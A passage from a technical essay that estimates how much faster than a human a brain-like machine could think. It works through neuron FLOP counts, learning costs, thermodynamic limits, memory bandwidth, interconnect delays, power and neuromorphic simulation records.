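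If such a neuron had 10,000 parameters and used each of them in one multiply-add per millisecond, it would need 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10¹⁸ for a whole brain. That would be a thousandth of the computation needed for the seven-layer network, but 17 times as much as a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron. The 2026 experiments vary the number of memory units to study how the complexity of single neurons affects a network, but they don't establish how many a real neuron would need.

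#### A large total but a short chain

The seven-layer network does an enormous amount of arithmetic, but most of it can happen at the same time. Each unit in the first layer adds up 1,278 × 35 = 44,730 numbers, which takes 16 rounds if a machine adds them in pairs. Each unit in the next six layers adds up 128 × 35 = 4,480 numbers, which takes 13 rounds. With one multiplication and one non-linear function per layer, the chain is:

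| Part of the network | Arithmetic steps in a row |
|---|---|
| First layer | 1 + 16 + 1 = 18 |
| Next six layers | 6 × (1 + 13 + 1) = 90 |
| Output | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 |
| Total | 117 |

The network's roughly 18 million FLOPs have a serial depth of only 117 steps. At eight clock cycles per step and a billion cycles a second, those steps take 0.94 microseconds. The network has to run once for each millisecond of simulated time, so it could run about 1,100 times faster than the neuron. If every step also waits 30 cycles for the cache, the speedup is about 225.

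The detailed simulation may need less arithmetic, but its chain of sequential calculations is probably longer. It has to take at least ten steps per millisecond, and at each step it calculates exponentials and then the voltages along the whole dendritic tree.

Running the network in its shortest possible time would take a great deal of hardware. A machine that does all the multiplications in one of the later layers at once needs 573,000 multipliers. At 20,000 transistors each, they would take more than half the transistors in a V100 to model a single neuron. Beniaguev's result therefore casts much more doubt on estimates of how large a brain-like machine must be than on the claim that such a machine could be fast.

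### The cost of learning

Simple learning rules add a few FLOPs each time a synapse changes. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning per spike through a synapse. This puts the upper limit for learning across the whole brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same as the limit for signaling. Sarpeshkar allows at least ten FLOPs for learning per spike.

Second-order learning methods would take far more arithmetic. They use the rate at which the slope of the error changes as well as the slope itself, and the arithmetic per update rises steeply with the size of the network. Christiano thinks the brain is extremely unlikely to use them. A brain could instead make random changes and keep those that lead to a reward. This takes little arithmetic per change but a lot of practice, and the neuroscientist Blake Richards told Carlsmith that people learn from less data than such a method would need.

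Energy use gives a rough limit on how much computation learning adds. By Lennie's figures, more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, so learning can't use more than signalling does. If computation rose in proportion to energy, learning would at most double the total. This is weak evidence, because some chemical processes use very little energy but take a lot of computation to simulate.

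Learning could require more arithmetic if it changes more than the synapses. Neurons also adjust their ion channels and firing thresholds, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may be tuning the channels, which far outnumber synapses. The total would also rise if a machine had to update every synapse at every time step to learn.

Even if real neurons are as complicated as the seven-layer network, learning may be fairly simple. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that most of it would happen in the input layer, which represents the synapses, while the other layers stay fixed because they represent the cell's physics. But gradient descent would still have to send an error signal back through all seven layers to reach the synapses. This would roughly double the computation, to 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.

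### From groups of neurons to single molecules

The choice of how much biology to include can change the total far more than any uncertainty about the number of neurons. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of simulating a human brain at many levels of detail. Carlsmith and AI Impacts quote these totals, and the last column divides each by 100 billion neurons:

| What the simulation includes | FLOP/s for the brain | FLOP/s per neuron |
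|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10⁷ |
| Electrical behaviour within cells | 10²² | 10¹¹ |
| Cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10³² |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, attendees put the necessary level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry. They weren't a representative sample of neuroscientists, and even this range spans a factor of ten million in the computation required.

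The higher figures estimate the computation needed to simulate biology, which can be far more than it takes to do the same job. Carlsmith gives the example of the 6502, a simple processor that ran at about a million cycles a second. Programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer with a clock about a thousand times faster, and the simulated chip managed only about a thousand cycles a second. The simulation therefore used about a million clock cycles for each cycle of the original chip.

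Something similar may be true of neurons. One locust neuron helps the insect avoid collisions, and researchers think its channels and dendrites in effect calculate logarithms and multiply. A program could do those few calculations directly. Some evidence also suggests that the brain uses many neurons to represent one quantity. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that about ten variables could describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. If a machine could work with those variables instead of the neurons, even 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might be more than it needs.

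### What the retina suggests

The retina is a good place to test how much detail matters because researchers know roughly what it does and can measure its inputs and outputs. It has about 100 million light-sensitive cells and sends signals to the brain along the fibres of about a million ganglion cells.

Moravec estimated a billion calculations a second for the retina, or 1,000 for each ganglion cell, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the brain. Hodgkin–Huxley models of the ganglion cells alone would need 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 1,200 times his figure for the whole retina. If Moravec described the retina's task correctly, most of the detail in those models is unnecessary for it.

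Tests on ganglion cells give his approach some support. A linear-nonlinear model adds up the recent light in a patch of the image, using fixed weights, and passes the total through a single curve. In a 2016 talk quoted by Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Markus Meister reported that the output of such a model correlated 80% with real responses to a film of natural scenes. The cells' responses to repeated showings correlated about 85 to 90% with each other. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a three-layer artificial network on salamander cells and reported a correlation above 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the cells themselves. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that ganglion cells require a deep network.

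The retina is less informative about the cortex. Signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction, and some of the best-known dendritic effects don't occur there. Results from the retina therefore can't show whether modeling cortical neurons with NMDA receptors takes a network as large as Beniaguev's.

### The limit set by heat

Physics sets a limit on how much irreversible computation the brain can do with its energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat, which depends on the temperature T and on Boltzmann's constant k. At body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero:

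minimum energy per bit = k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²² because he uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, which is less than half the formula's value at body temperature.

A seven-layer network for every neuron would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If the brain did that much arithmetic, it would have enough energy to erase only about three bits per FLOP. Ordinary arithmetic circuits erase more than that. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into a 9-bit answer, so at least seven bits are lost if the circuit doesn't keep the original numbers. The brain is therefore very unlikely to be doing the equivalent of 2 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOPs a second.

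The limit applies to the brain, not to programs that simulate it. A simulation can use many FLOPs to calculate what a cell's physics does without erasing any bits, so a detailed simulation could need more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. In principle, reversible computers could also avoid the limit by not erasing intermediate results. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain's abilities takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

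The brain probably operates far below this limit. Sandberg cites a 2010 study by Monteforte and Wolf in which a network of simple model neurons lost about one bit of information per spike. A brain with 100 billion neurons, each spiking once a second, would lose 10¹¹ bits a second at that rate, about 70 billion times less than its energy supply allows.

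## Turning operation counts into the speed of a real machine

The FLOP counts for a whole brain give a second limit on a machine's speed, besides the one set by the chain of steps behind each spike:

speedup = usable FLOP/s of the machine / FLOP/s of the brain

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. At best, then, one H100 could run a brain-like machine at human speed. Running it 10,000 times faster would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 10,000 chips.

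| FLOP/s of the brain | H100s for human speed | H100s for 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 1 million |
| 2 × 10²¹ (a seven-layer network for every neuron) | 2 million | 20 billion |

These counts assume that every arithmetic unit is always busy, which is rarely true. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation ran on 18,432 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Together they could perform 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the program sustained only 2.4 × 10¹⁶, or about 1%. At 1%, all the chip counts in the table rise a hundredfold. Programs that mostly multiply large matrices use a much larger share of the available speed, so 1% is probably too pessimistic for a machine designed for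 its task.

The book's formula assumes unlimited hardware and gives a serial limit. The speedup of a real machine can't exceed the lower of that limit and the one set by its total computing power. Suppose the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each chip supplies that much, and the serial limit is 10,000. A machine with 100 fully used chips can run at most 100 times faster than a person. With 10,000 chips the two limits are equal, and with a million chips the speedup is still 10,000, because most of the chips sit idle while each chain of steps finishes. If the serial limit is only 100, as it was for 1,000 operations in a row in every tenth of a millisecond, chips beyond the first hundred add no speed.

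When the two limits are close together, a machine can also fall short of both, because it loses time to each. If both limits are 10,000, the bound of W/P + S guarantees only 5,000.

### Storing and fetching the weights

A count of FLOPs leaves out storing the synaptic weights and moving them to the arithmetic units. At one byte per weight, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 100 terabytes. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia study of how fast hardware could run language models, describes a typical current AI chip as having 96 gigabytes of memory. A brain's weights would fill about 1,000 such chips, or 10,000 if the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a single GPU from 2021 could do a brain's arithmetic at human speed but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed.

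Feng and colleagues saved memory by recreating synapses when needed instead of storing them. Whenever a neuron spikes, their program uses a random number generator to recreate that neuron's synapses, including their targets and strengths. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22% of its previous level. The method works because the synapses in their model are random and never change. Learning gives particular synapses particular strengths, so a machine that thinks has to store them.

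The weights also have to reach the arithmetic units in time. The chip in the Nvidia study can read 4 terabytes a second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. If each synapse receives one spike a second, and the program fetches a weight only when a spike arrives, the machine reads each weight once per simulated second on average:

speedup = 1 second / 24 milliseconds ≈ 42

The study also gives figures for faster kinds of memory. The table applies the same calculation to each, assuming just enough chips to hold 10¹⁴ one-byte weights.

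| Memory | Chips needed | Time to read everything once | Highest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, the stacked DRAM beside current AI chips | 1,040 | 24 ms | 42 |
| HBM4, its successor | 520 | 11 ms | 94 |
| Advanced DRAM stacked on the chip | 2,800 | 1.2 ms | 830 |
| SRAM, the six-transistor kind, on the chip itself | 195,000 | 4.4 µs | 230,000 |

Adding chips raises these limits in proportion, since each chip then holds fewer weights and all the chips read at once. With HBM3, a speedup of 10,000 takes about 250,000 chips. The arithmetic alone would need only 1,000, at one FLOP per spike through a synapse. At such speeds, a machine with SRAM needs fewer chips than one with HBM3, even though SRAM is bulky and expensive. If neurons averaged 0.1 spikes a second, the HBM3 machine would need only 25,000 chips. But a program that fetched every weight in every simulated millisecond would run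 24 times slower than a brain on the smallest HBM3 machine.

Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume the chips always read at full speed. A neuron's targets are scattered across memory, and the processor does very little arithmetic on each weight it fetches. According to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), large simulations with simple neurons spent more time delivering spikes to their targets within each node than on either updating the neurons or sending spikes between nodes.

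*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also names memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4. El Capitan, a leading supercomputer of 2024, does about 42,400 times as much arithmetic per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Estimates that count only FLOPs therefore become more misleading with each generation of chips.

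### Correcting the matrix calculation of 2025

Memory bandwidth also changes the result of a calculation from the LessWrong discussion of the book. A commenter imagined 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others, and treated one round of spikes as the multiplication of two matrices, or grids of numbers, with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns each:

2 × 7,000³ ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ FLOPs

The commenter estimated that an H100 would take about a millisecond, or a million clock cycles, to do this. If neurons spike every 10 milliseconds, the chip would be only ten times faster than the neurons.

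Another commenter pointed out the mistake. The weights do form a 7,000 × 7,000 grid, but the neurons' activity at any moment is a single list of 7,000 numbers, which mathematicians call a vector. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes far less work:

2 × 7,000² ≈ 10⁸ FLOPs

That is 7,000 times less arithmetic, but the chip doesn't become 7,000 times faster. An H100 could do 10⁸ FLOPs in 0.1 microseconds, but it first has to fetch 49 million weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the top speed of a language model by dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights, and the same method works here. With two bytes per weight and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second:

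time per step = 98 megabytes / 4 terabytes per second ≈ 25 microseconds

speedup = 10 milliseconds / 25 microseconds = 400

One-byte weights would raise the speedup to about 800. If the chip kept these weights in SRAM with a bandwidth of 117 terabytes a second, a step would take 0.4 microseconds and the speedup would be about 24,000. That figure leaves out the few microseconds a GPU needs to start and finish any calculation. For neurons that need an update every millisecond, all these speedups would be a tenth as large.

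The commenter's original figure is correct for running many copies of the same network at once. To advance 7,000 copies by one step each, a chip multiplies two matrices, and it can use every weight it fetches for all the copies. In one millisecond the H100 would simulate a total of 70 seconds across 7,000 copies, each running only ten times faster than real neurons. The same effect applies to a whole brain. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the 1,000 GPUs that can hold one brain's weights could run 1,000 copies of it at once. Current chips are much better suited to running many copies of a mind than to running one mind very fast.

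### Waiting for signals

A machine with thousands of chips also has to send spikes between them. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that this gets harder as machines grow, because the number of connections needed for fast communication rises faster than the number of processors. By its figures, a machine that ran 10,000 times faster than a brain would have to follow between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ links a second. In 2014, the fastest computer on the test that AI Impacts used reached about 2 × 10¹³.

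Distance causes a separate problem, which faster chips can't solve. At 10,000 times human speed, a simulated millisecond lasts 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and a signal in a cable only about 20. If the chips have to exchange results once in every simulated millisecond, then:

highest speedup = 1 millisecond / time for the exchange

| What the machine waits for in each simulated millisecond | Time | Highest speedup |
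|---|---|---|
| One hop between chips in Anton, a specialised supercomputer | 50 ns | 20,000 |
| One hop, as Davies and colleagues assume | 100 ns | 10,000 |
| Combining results from fewer than 16 chips | 200 ns | 5,000 |
| One hop on LineShine, as measured | 1.07 µs | 930 |
| Combining results from more than 16 chips | 1.5 µs | 670 |
| A slower hop | 2 µs | 500 |

These limits apply however fast each chip is. The waits are often longer still, because all the processors wait for the slowest one. *OACM* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce such waiting, describes large simulations in which processors are often idle and the network fills with small, inefficient packets. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message was 357 bytes long, but network links typically reach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so their program bundles messages going the same way.

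#### How the brain's own delays help

The limits in the table are too strict for most connections between distant parts of the brain, because those connections are slow in the brain too. A machine has to deliver a spike only by the time it would have arrived in a real brain:

highest speedup = delay in the brain / delay in the machine

An axon that carries spikes at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres. A machine with a 2-microsecond hop can reproduce that connection at up to 5,000 times human speed. For an unmyelinated axon that takes 100 milliseconds, the limit is 50,000 times. The fastest axons set the lowest limit. Their spikes take 0.8 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres and another millisecond to cross the synapse, and this total of 1.8 milliseconds limits the machine to 900 times human speed.

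Feng and colleagues use this slack. The delays in their model average 75.7 time steps and range from 1 to 354. In each step, the program first sends the spikes that must arrive immediately, then uses the remaining time to send spikes that are due later. The new method also spares each processor from sorting through messages meant for others. Overall, it improved performance by 59 to 262% over a standard method. But the machine still has to wait for spikes that are due after a single step.

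An engineer can reduce that wait by keeping neighbouring neurons together. If a simulated brain is divided among 10,000 chips, each holds about 10 million neurons, and most connections with very short delays can stay within a chip or go to the chip next to it. A 50-nanosecond hop to the next chip is short enough to reproduce a 0.2-millisecond synaptic delay at up to 4,000 times human speed, and a 1-millisecond delay at up to 20,000 times. Long cables can carry the slower connections. A signal takes half a microsecond to cross a 100-metre building, which allows a speedup of up to 20,000 for connections that take 10 milliseconds in the brain, and up to 3,600 for those that take 1.8 milliseconds.

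Communication delays don't rule out speedups in the thousands, but a machine built from ordinary servers that all wait for one another at every step couldn't reach them. A speedup of 10,000 would need either very short links or some tolerance for spikes that arrive late on the fastest long connections. Nobody knows how much those late spikes would harm thinking.

### One circuit for every connection

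In the comments on Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a more extreme machine, in which every connection in an artificial network would have its own circuit for multiplying a number by a weight and adding the result to a total. Each synapse in the brain is likewise its own piece of hardware, and the engineer put the brain's "clock speed" at about 1,000 steps a second. At the H100's clock speed of 1.755 GHz, the machine would take 1.755 billion steps a second, and the engineer concluded that it would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

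The engineer calculated that an H100 contains the equivalent of 563,818 multiply-and-add circuits, so a network with 175 billion weights and a circuit for each one would need the silicon of about 310,000 H100s. The true figure is about twice that, because each multiply-and-add counts as two FLOPs and the engineer counted it as one. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, since slower systems that share their hardware earn much more for the same silicon and power.

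Erdil objected that a machine this large couldn't run its clock that fast. With 10¹⁵ circuits, about one for each synapse in a brain, the silicon would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so a clock that waited for signals to cross the machine would run at 300 kHz at most, or 300 times the brain's 1 kHz. Calculations that needed several crossings would be slower still. Erdil allowed that a machine this slow might give off so little heat that engineers could stack its circuits in three dimensions and shorten the distances.

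The engineer replied that modern machines don't run everything on one clock. Designers would divide the circuits among perhaps 10,000 chips, group the chips by layer of the network, and connect them with optical links. Each chip would keep its fast clock, and a signal between distant chips would take more cycles. Erdil answered that extra cycles delay the result just as a slower clock would.

Erdil is right about signals that have to cross the whole machine, but most signals in a brain don't cross the whole brain, and many of those that do are slow. Two square kilometres of silicon would be about 1.4 kilometres across, and a signal in optical fibre would take 7 microseconds to cross it. That allows a speedup of 1,400 times for a connection that takes 10 milliseconds in the brain, and about 260 times for one that takes 1.8 milliseconds.

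The machine is so big mainly because each circuit multiplies 16-bit numbers. A simple synapse might need only an 8-bit adder (224 transistors) and eight bits of SRAM (48 transistors). At 272 transistors per synapse, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take up as much silicon as about 340,000 to 3.4 million H100s, which have 80 billion transistors each. Laid flat, the silicon would form a square 18 to 58 metres across, which a signal could cross in 0.1 to 0.3 microseconds. Even for a connection that takes 1.8 milliseconds in the brain, the speedup would then be limited to between 6,000 and 20,000 times. This estimate leaves out the wires, which would probably take up more room than the adders, so the real machine would be larger and somewhat slower.

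The millionfold speedup also assumes that the machine finishes a whole layer of the network in one clock cycle. In a later comment, the engineer allowed ten cycles per layer, which would require a 10 GHz clock for a millionfold speedup. At the H100's clock speed, ten cycles take 5.7 nanoseconds, which gives a speedup of 175,000. That calculation allowed for only one metre of cable in total, far too little for a machine that fills a large room.

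If every synapse had its own circuit, a synapse that receives one spike a second in the brain would use its circuit only 10,000 times a second, even in a machine running at 10,000 times human speed. The circuit could handle more than a billion spikes a second, so synapses could share circuits, as long as the machine could fetch their weights quickly enough.

### Why the brain is slow

A faster machine also uses more power. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that this is why brains are slow. Cannell calculates that electronic switches could operate millions of times a second even at the brain's very low voltages, but power use rises in proportion to speed. By Cannell's estimate, an artificial brain as efficient as a real one would use 10 watts at 1 kHz, 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. An animal with only 10 watts for its brain can have a large, slow memory or a small,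 fast one. Cannell thinks the large one is more useful because an animal has to store what it learns over a lifetime.

Cannell adds that at 1 GHz a brain-sized machine would be hotter than the surface of the sun. That calculation assumes the machine loses heat only by radiating it. But blood cools a real brain, and air or liquid cools chips. The machine also doesn't have to be the size of a brain.

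Current hardware is less efficient than this because it has to fetch weights. A brain stores each weight at the synapse that uses it, but a GPU has to move weights from memory chips about 3 centimetres away. Cannell estimates that reading a brain's weights once would take about 3 kilojoules, so reading them all 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. If the machine fetched a weight only when a spike arrived, at an average of one spike a second, it would need 3 kilowatts at human speed and 30 megawatts at 10,000 times human speed.

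*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, by Cannell, quotes and disputes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky bases this view on the thousands of ions that the brain has to pump back across the membrane along each stretch of axon and dendrite before that stretch can fire again. Cannell replies that a synapse multiplies a signal by a weight, which takes more than flipping a switch. Because the synapse does this with a varying quantity of charge rather than with digits, Cannell argues, it needs many charged particles to get a reasonably precise answer, and he estimates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them.

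The two also disagree about how much energy each bit requires. Cannell allows up to one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for reliable operation, about 50 times Landauer's minimum at body temperature. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply from April 2023, objects that a computer erasing a bit can recover part of the energy that represents it, so physics doesn't require the computer to lose the whole amount, even for very reliable operation. This is a sound objection to calling Cannell's figure a law of physics, but a weaker one to using it for practical machines, because ordinary chips don't recover that energy.

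This dispute has little effect on whether a machine could think 10,000 times faster. The brain uses about 20 watts. The table shows how much power a machine would need under each view, and with the efficiency of an H100, which performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts.

| Efficiency of the machine | Power at human speed | Power at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Half a million times better than the brain | 40 microwatts | 0.4 watts |
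| Equal to the brain | 20 watts | 200 kilowatts |
| H100, fully used, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain | 700 watts | 7 megawatts |
| 250,000 H100-class chips, enough to fetch the weights from HBM3 | – | 175 megawatts |

If Yudkowsky is right, fast thinking could take very little power on future hardware. If Cannell is right, it will always take a lot, but a large data centre could supply enough for even the last row. Commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* similarly argued that a company can build an artificial brain the size of a factory and give it a power station, which evolution couldn't do for an animal. This is compatible with Cannell's conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock speed. That conclusion doesn't limit how much faster than a person either of them could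 think.

### Does power density also give 10,000?

Max H defended the book with a different argument about energy, comparing the heat that chips and brains give off per unit of volume. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, which is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. A brain that gives off 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres averages 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. In the 2025 discussion, Max H put the ratio at roughly 10,000 and wrote that it was no coincidence that clock speeds give much the same answer.

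The argument has a sound basis. At a given voltage, a circuit produces heat in proportion to its clock speed. If engineers could build the brain's circuits in silicon with the same energy per operation and the same density, and could remove 10,000 times as much heat, the circuits could run 10,000 times as fast.

But Max H's own inputs give a different number:

1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000

The result also depends on the thickness of the chip, which Max H assumed. The transistors and their wiring occupy only a thin surface layer. If the volume includes only that layer, and it is a hundredth of a millimetre thick, the ratio is 10 million. If the volume includes a cooling block 10 centimetres tall, the ratio is 1,000. A server with eight H100s gives off around 10 kilowatts and takes up about 150 litres. That is 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, only seven times the brain's figure.

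Heat is also a poor measure of computation when devices differ in efficiency. The filament of an incandescent bulb has a very high power density and computes nothing. An H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain for what may be the same amount of arithmetic, so even with 100,000 times the brain's power density, it would do only about 2,900 times as much computation per unit of volume. A machine can also use that computation to run many slow minds instead of one fast one.

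The two calculations agree on 10,000 by coincidence, so their agreement adds no support to the book's figure. They share only the fact that chips switch fast and get hot, and an input of one can change without affecting the result of the other. If the work of a spike took a chain of a million operations instead of 1,000, the book's speedup would fall from 10,000 to 10, but chips and brains would give off as much heat as before. If Max H had assumed a chip ten times as thick, the power-density ratio would fall to 10,000, but transistors would switch just as fast.

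## Checking the estimate against brain simulations

Some machines run model neurons 10,000 times faster than real ones, but these machines hold very few neurons. The largest simulations run much slower than a brain. A speedup below one means the simulation is slower than biology, so a simulation with a speedup of 0.1 takes ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

### Circuits that behave like neurons

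The fastest model neurons are in BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University. It doesn't calculate a neuron's voltage. Each neuron is a small analog circuit, whose voltages vary continuously instead of representing binary digits, and the circuit obeys the same kind of equation as the cell. In the simplest case:

C × (rate of change of V) = (E − V) / R + input current

V is the voltage, E its resting level, C the capacitance and R the resistance through which charge leaks away. A capacitor and a resistor on a chip follow the same equation as a membrane, but with a much shorter time constant, R × C. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that this shorter time constant produces the 10,000-fold speedup. *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian Inference in Spiking Neural Networks* reports that a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds becomes 1 microsecond on the chip.

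Adding up a neuron's inputs takes no arithmetic either. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works in the second generation, BrainScaleS-2. A spike that reaches a synapse circuit sets off a pulse of current about 4 nanoseconds long, and the stored weight determines the pulse's height. Many synapses feed the same wire, so their currents add together. When the neuron's voltage crosses the threshold, the circuit sends a digital signal to other neurons and resets. This process doesn't use time steps or need a chain of 1,000 switches for each spike.

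The disadvantage is that every neuron and synapse needs its own circuit. A first-generation system uses a whole wafer, a disc of silicon 20 centimetres across, with 384 chips of 512 neuron circuits each. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) puts a wafer's capacity at up to 180,000 neurons and 40 million synapses, or only about 220 synapses per neuron. Engineers can join circuits to make neurons with up to 14,000 synapses, but then a chip holds only about eight neurons. A brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 2.5 million wafers. Analog circuits also vary slightly from one to the next, so researchers have to calibrate them.

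BrainScaleS-2 runs only about 1,000 times faster than biology. One chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). Its transistors are smaller than the first generation's, so transistor speed probably wasn't the reason for the lower speedup. Communication and learning are more likely reasons.

Spike traffic rises in proportion to the speedup, and *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* notes that the traffic influenced most design decisions in the first generation. On a BrainScaleS-2 chip, up to 64 neurons share each row of synapses, which accepts at most 125 million spikes a second. If all 64 fired 100 times a second in biological time, they would use about half that capacity at a speedup of 10,000 and 5% at 1,000.

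Schemmel and colleagues call the first generation's inflexible learning rule its main shortcoming. The second generation adds a small digital processor that can run many learning rules, but running them takes time. At the chip's clock rate of 250 MHz, a simulated millisecond lasts 25 clock cycles at a speedup of 10,000 and 250 cycles at a speedup of 1,000.

### A square millimetre of cortex

Digital machines don't need a separate circuit for each neuron, so they can run larger networks. Their standard test is Potjans and Diesmann's 2014 model, which is based on about a dozen experimental studies. It represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface, with 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons in four layers and about 300 million synapses, according to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024). Programs usually simulate it in steps of 0.1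 milliseconds.

Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review a decade of attempts to speed up simulations of one brain model. At first, one second of brain time took several minutes to simulate. By 2018, a cluster of 12 computers had run the model at 0.4 times real time, and a single GPU had run it at 0.5 times real time.

SpiNNaker, a machine with thousands of small, low-power processors, was designed to simulate neurons at exactly biological speed. In 2018 it ran at only a twentieth of that speed because its software distributed the neurons poorly among the processors. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) reports that better software on the same type of chip brought it up to biological speed.

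In 2021 a GPU ran a simulation at 1.4 times biological speed. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) reported that an ordinary server could also exceed biological speed. The next large gains came from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. In 2022 a machine with 345 FPGA nodes reached 4 times biological speed. In 2023 Kauth and colleagues reached 20 times biological speed with only 35 FPGAs, by designing the links between them for this kind of work. The best single GPU that year reached 3.7 times.

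The record speedup of 20 still stood in 2026. It remains the fastest entry in *Performance benchmarking*, the list of results in the PD14 model's documentation. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) also cites no faster result. The machine it describes reached a speedup of 1.2 with just two FPGAs.

### What happens in each time step

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) describes a cycle typical of digital simulations. At every time step, all the processors wake together, add the weights of the spikes that arrived during the previous step, update their neurons and send out any new spikes. No processor can safely move on until it has received every spike due. In Al Hafiz and Podobas's design, 20 processing cores form a ring, and a signal has to travel around it at the end of each step to notify every core that the step is complete.

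At a speedup of 20, a 0.1-millisecond step has to finish in 5 microseconds. At 100, it has to finish in 1 microsecond. Senk and colleagues point out that sending a message between computers takes about 5 microseconds on an older supercomputer network and 0.5 on a modern one, before the machine does any arithmetic. GPUs have a different delay. Starting a piece of work on a GPU takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one leading program does this four times per step:

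highest speedup = 100 microseconds / (4 × 2.5 microseconds) = 10

The simulated neurons themselves could run faster. By the earlier estimate, the chain of switches for a simple neuron takes 0.137 microseconds per update. The record machine takes 5 microseconds, about 36 times as long, because each of its FPGAs has to process about 2,200 neurons and the spikes that reach them. By Senk and colleagues' figures, about 96,000 spikes reach synapses in each step, or 2,700 per FPGA, and the machine has to apply the right weight to each one.

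Senk and colleagues think a speedup of 100 is plausible for dedicated machines. Halving the width of a chip's features makes room for four times as many transistors, and a simulation with enough parallel work could then run four times faster. By that rule, moving the record machine's design from 28-nanometre technology to about 13 would raise its speedup from 20 to 100, if its links were fast enough. Senk and colleagues doubt that CPUs and GPUs will reach a speedup of even 10 without much better algorithms.

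The brain's own signal delays can also let processors communicate less often, as they do on LineShine. In the fruit-fly model described below, every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach its target, so the processors need to exchange spikes only once per simulated millisecond.

### From a fly to a human brain

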